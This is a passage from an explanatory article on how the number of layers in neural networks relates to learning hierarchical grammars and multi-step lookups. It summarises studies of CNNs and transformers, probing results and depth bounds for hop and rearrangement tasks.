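However, depth alone is not enough. Suppose class X expanded into AB or BA, and class Y into AA or BB. A and B would then be equally common at each position in both classes, so counting pairs would not help tell the classes apart. When Cagnetta and colleagues removed the correlations between low-level features and classes from their grammars, deep CNNs did little better than guessing, even after training on more than 90% of all possible inputs. A network can apparently learn a hierarchy only if its lower levels, taken separately, contain some information about the class.

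### What each layer comes to ignore

To find out how the trained CNNs solved the task, Cagnetta and colleagues swapped synonyms in the input and measured how each layer reacted:

sensitivity = average squared change after a swap ÷ average squared difference between two unrelated inputs

A score of 0 means that the layer's activations don't depend on which synonym it receives. In a network trained on a three-level grammar, swapping the lowest-level synonyms didn't affect activations from the second layer onwards, swapping synonyms one level up didn't affect them from the third layer onwards, and so on. Each level needs one extra layer because a single linear step can't, in general, give the same result for every synonym.

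This is a feature hierarchy in the strict sense, since each layer represents the next level up and discards which particular lower-level features encoded it. A CNN's receptive fields favour this order, but the task can be learned without them. Fully connected networks, whose neurons take input from the entire layer below, learned it from similar numbers of examples.

### Predicting the last symbol

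Cagnetta and Wyart (2024), in *Towards a theory of how the structure of language is acquired*, dropped the class labels and trained networks to predict the last symbol of a string from the others. Neighbouring symbols come from the same parent, while distant ones share only a remote ancestor, so the relationship between them is weaker and takes more data to detect. To use relationships that reach up l levels of the tree, a network needs roughly:

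examples = v × m^(2l − 1) ÷ (1 − m/v)

This formula applies to symbols that expand into pairs. With 32 symbols and eight synonyms, it gives about 340 examples for the first level, 22,000 for the second and 1.4 million for the third. The error of trained transformers fell in steps at roughly these numbers of examples.

The classifiers had learned all the levels at the same training set size, but these networks learned them one at a time, starting with the lowest. The training objective therefore affected when the levels were learned, but not which layers represented them. In a CNN built to match the tree, only layers above a given level came to ignore its synonyms, and they did so at about the training set size where the error dropped.

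*Scaling Laws and Representation Learning in Simple Hierarchical Languages* (Cagnetta, Favero and colleagues, 2025) extended this work by comparing transformers and CNNs on the same grammars. Each further level required m² times as many examples for a transformer but only m times as many for a CNN. With four synonyms, that is 16 times as many for the transformer and four times as many for the CNN. The paper also tested networks with the small windows of a CNN but separate weights at every position. On the higher levels, these slowed down much as the transformers did. The CNN's advantage therefore comes mainly from sharing weights, which lets it apply a rule learned at one position to all the others.

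As in the CNNs, the transformers' final layer kept the identity of the high-level symbols but not how they had been expanded. The study reports this only for the final layer, so it doesn't show where in a transformer each level of the hierarchy first appears.

### Transformers that learn to parse

Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained 12-layer GPT-2-style transformers on strings from context-free grammars and examined every layer. In a context-free grammar, each rule replaces one symbol with a sequence of others, regardless of the symbols around it. Their main grammars have seven levels and produce strings of up to 729 tokens. These grammars are also ambiguous, because the same few tokens can come from different symbols and only the wider context shows which one. Given the beginning of a string, the models usually completed it correctly.

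Allen-Zhu and Li then trained linear probes to identify the symbols above each token in the tree, which the models had never been shown. For the hardest grammar, probes on the last layer of the standard GPT-2 design scored:

| Level of the tree | Untrained model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Just above the tokens | 71% | 100% |
| Second | 50% | 98% |
| Third | 45% | 94% |
| Fourth | 59% | 88% |
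| Just below the root | 69% | 86% |

Each level has only three symbols, so even probes on the untrained model do fairly well.

Symbols nearer the root could be read only from deeper layers and emerged later. After five rounds of training, probes scored 99.5% on symbols just above the tokens but only 69% on those just below the root, no better than in the untrained model. Lower levels of the tree therefore appear in earlier layers in transformers as well as CNNs.

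A likely reason for this order is that the model can't identify a symbol until it has identified the symbols below it. Abstraction then rises with depth because each level takes another sequential step. Range of context can't explain the order in a transformer, because the first layer can draw on all the earlier tokens.

The model stores information about a symbol near the last token of the stretch it covers, just as language models represent a word split into several tokens at the last of them. Attention heads at these end tokens tend to attend to the nearest earlier end tokens. Allen-Zhu and Li compare this to dynamic programming, a standard parsing method that parses short stretches first and then joins neighbouring ones into longer stretches. They can't say exactly which version the model uses, because very many would fit the evidence.

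DeBERTa, a descendant of BERT trained to fill in missing tokens, scored only 78% at the level just below the root of the tree. Allen-Zhu and Li suggest that the 20 or so tokens around a gap are usually enough to fill it, so training does little to make the model work out the top of the tree.

A more recent theory, in *Deep networks learn to parse uniform-depth context-free languages from local statistics* (2026), predicts how many examples networks need to learn to parse, and experiments with several architectures confirmed the prediction. The theory covers a supervised task and has not yet been extended to next-token prediction. It also assumes a particular learning algorithm instead of deriving one from how networks are trained.

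### Looking up a chain of facts in one pass

Each layer can use only what earlier layers have computed, so the number of layers limits how long a chain of dependent operations can be in a single pass. *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* (Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky, 2024) shows that a computation does not always need one layer per step.

Their task extends what an induction head does. Start at the last letter of a string, find its previous occurrence, and move to the letter after that. This is one hop. The task is to make k hops in a row. Take this invented string:

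d e c d b c a b a

The last "a" leads to the "b" in position 8, because "b" follows the earlier "a". The next three hops lead to "c", "d" and "e", so the answer for four hops is "e".

Four hops seem to need four lookups in a row, but every position can work at the same time:

1. The first two layers find where one hop leads from each position, as in an induction head.
2. In the third layer, each position looks at the place its hop leads to and copies the destination stored there. It now has the result of two hops.
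3. The fourth layer does the same with the two-hop results, which gives four hops.

| Starting position | One hop | Two hops | Four hops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 (a) | 8 (b) | 6 (c) | 2 (e) |
| 8 (b) | 6 (c) | 4 (d) | None |
| 6 (c) | 4 (d) | 2 (e) | None |
| 4 (d) | 2 (e) | None | None |

Each extra layer doubles the reach. Sanford and colleagues prove that a transformer can make k hops with this many layers, where the logarithm is rounded down:

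layers = log₂ k + 2

Sixteen hops take six layers. If a well-known conjecture about parallel computing holds, no transformer of moderate width can do fundamentally better. Recurrent models, which read the text in order and carry a limited memory forward, need either as many layers as hops or a very large memory.

Small trained transformers followed the formula closely. Those with four layers could handle up to four hops, those with five up to eight, and those with six up to 16. Their attention patterns also matched intermediate results like those in the table, so training produced something similar to the doubling method.

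### Problems that outgrow a fixed number of layers

Some problems need more layers as the input gets longer. One example is keeping track of five objects through a long series of rearrangements. Under standard conjectures in complexity theory, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can do this for inputs of every length. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, prove that the number of layers only has to grow slowly. For n rearrangements, with the logarithm rounded up, it is enough to have:

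layers = 4 × log₂ n + 5

By this formula, 29 layers can handle 64 rearrangements and 77 layers can handle 262,144. The number of layers grows slowly because the model can again work by doubling, combining neighbouring rearrangements into pairs, pairs into fours, and so on.

Merrill and Sabharwal use the same idea to decide whether a path connects two points in a graph. A path of up to eight steps exists if some midpoint lies within four steps of both ends. For 128 points, 32 layers are enough, but the proof also assumes a workspace of n³ blank tokens, where n is the number of points. That is over two million tokens here. The proof shows what is possible in principle, but a language model reading a normal prompt does not have this workspace.

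The results for rearrangements matched experiments better. Merrill and Sabharwal trained transformers of different sizes and recorded the longest series of rearrangements each could track with at least 95% accuracy. Doubling the length took about 4.8 more layers. According to their fitted lines, a model with six layers could track about 23 rearrangements, and one with 24 layers about 310. Doubling the width of the six-layer model from 512 to 1,024 raised its limit only from 23 to 30.

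Writing out intermediate results also gives a language model more sequential steps, but for the problems above this is less efficient than adding layers. Merrill and Sabharwal show that a fixed-depth transformer still can't solve these problems if the number of written steps grows only as the logarithm of the input length. Sanford and colleagues find that a one-layer transformer needs at least k written tokens to make k hops, unless it is very wide. Sixteen hops take either six layers or one layer and at least 16 written tokens. Because a layer updates every position at once, each added layer can double the number of hops the model makes, while each written token passes on a single result.

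Written intermediate steps help more on problems where slow growth in depth is not enough, such as computing the output of an arbitrary logic circuit. Earlier work that Sanford and colleagues cite shows that a transformer can simulate any step-by-step program if the length of the text it writes can grow with the program's running time.

### Levels of composition and numbers of operations

In the grammars, each level is more abstract than the one below, and the network discards detail as it moves up, so depth corresponds to composition. In the hop task, depth corresponds only to the number of operations, because "e" is no more abstract than "a" and every layer after the second repeats the same operation.

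We can't tell from the number of layers a task needs whether a model climbs one level of the hierarchy per layer or doubles its reach per layer, because both would need similar depths for the same text. A tree that branches in two at every level has three levels above eight tokens and ten above 1,024, so its height grows as the logarithm of the length, as does the number of doublings needed to span the text.

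### From artificial tasks to trained models

The grammar results are difficult to apply to photographs. Cagnetta and colleagues applied their formula to the ten classes of CIFAR-10 by assuming three levels and 5 to 15 synonyms. This gave roughly 1,000 to 30,000 examples, which is comparable to what modern networks need. But the number of synonyms is a guess, and the resulting range is too wide to test the formula rigorously.

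Deza and colleagues rearranged the pixels of every CIFAR-10 photograph in the same way before training. This removed the advantage of CNNs over fully connected networks at recognising objects, but had much less effect on judging texture or average colour. Object recognition therefore depends on local structure, as the theory assumes. The experiment doesn't show how many levels that structure has, because the rearrangement destroys edges as well as everything built from them.

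Cagnetta and Wyart trained small character-level transformers on text from Shakespeare and Wikipedia. With a short context window, more data eventually stopped helping. In the Shakespeare experiment, doubling the window raised the amount of data at which this happened about sevenfold. This supports the link they draw between the amount of data and the range of context a model can use, but it doesn't show which layers represent which level of the hierarchy.

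English may also need much less depth than the artificial grammars. Allen-Zhu and Li found that a GPT-2 with only about 100,000 weights could learn a grammar derived from real English sentences, which average 28 tokens. Real text also allows shortcuts, and Cagnetta and Wyart cite earlier findings that transformers don't consistently learn a hierarchical explanation when a simpler one fits the training data equally well.

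This may help explain why Liu and colleagues found that most middle layers of language models do similar work instead of building successive levels. They suggest that the residual design may encourage layers to do similar work. But Allen-Zhu and Li's models have the same design and still represented the levels in order, so the design doesn't prevent layers from building successive levels.

The limit on sequential steps carries over more directly, because it applies to any transformer with a fixed number of layers, whatever its training data. The doubling method carries over less surely, since a proof that suitable weights exist doesn't mean that training on general text will find them. But it changes how much extra depth we should expect harder problems to use. The family stories that Curth and colleagues used ranged from two to ten relationships, which is just over two doublings. At one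 to five layers per doubling, an efficient model would need only about 2 to 11 more layers for the longest stories. Some of the larger models showed a delay of several layers, which is within that range. The smaller models mostly showed no delay, but they also answered poorly at every length, so their results are weak evidence about how a model that can solve the problem uses its layers.
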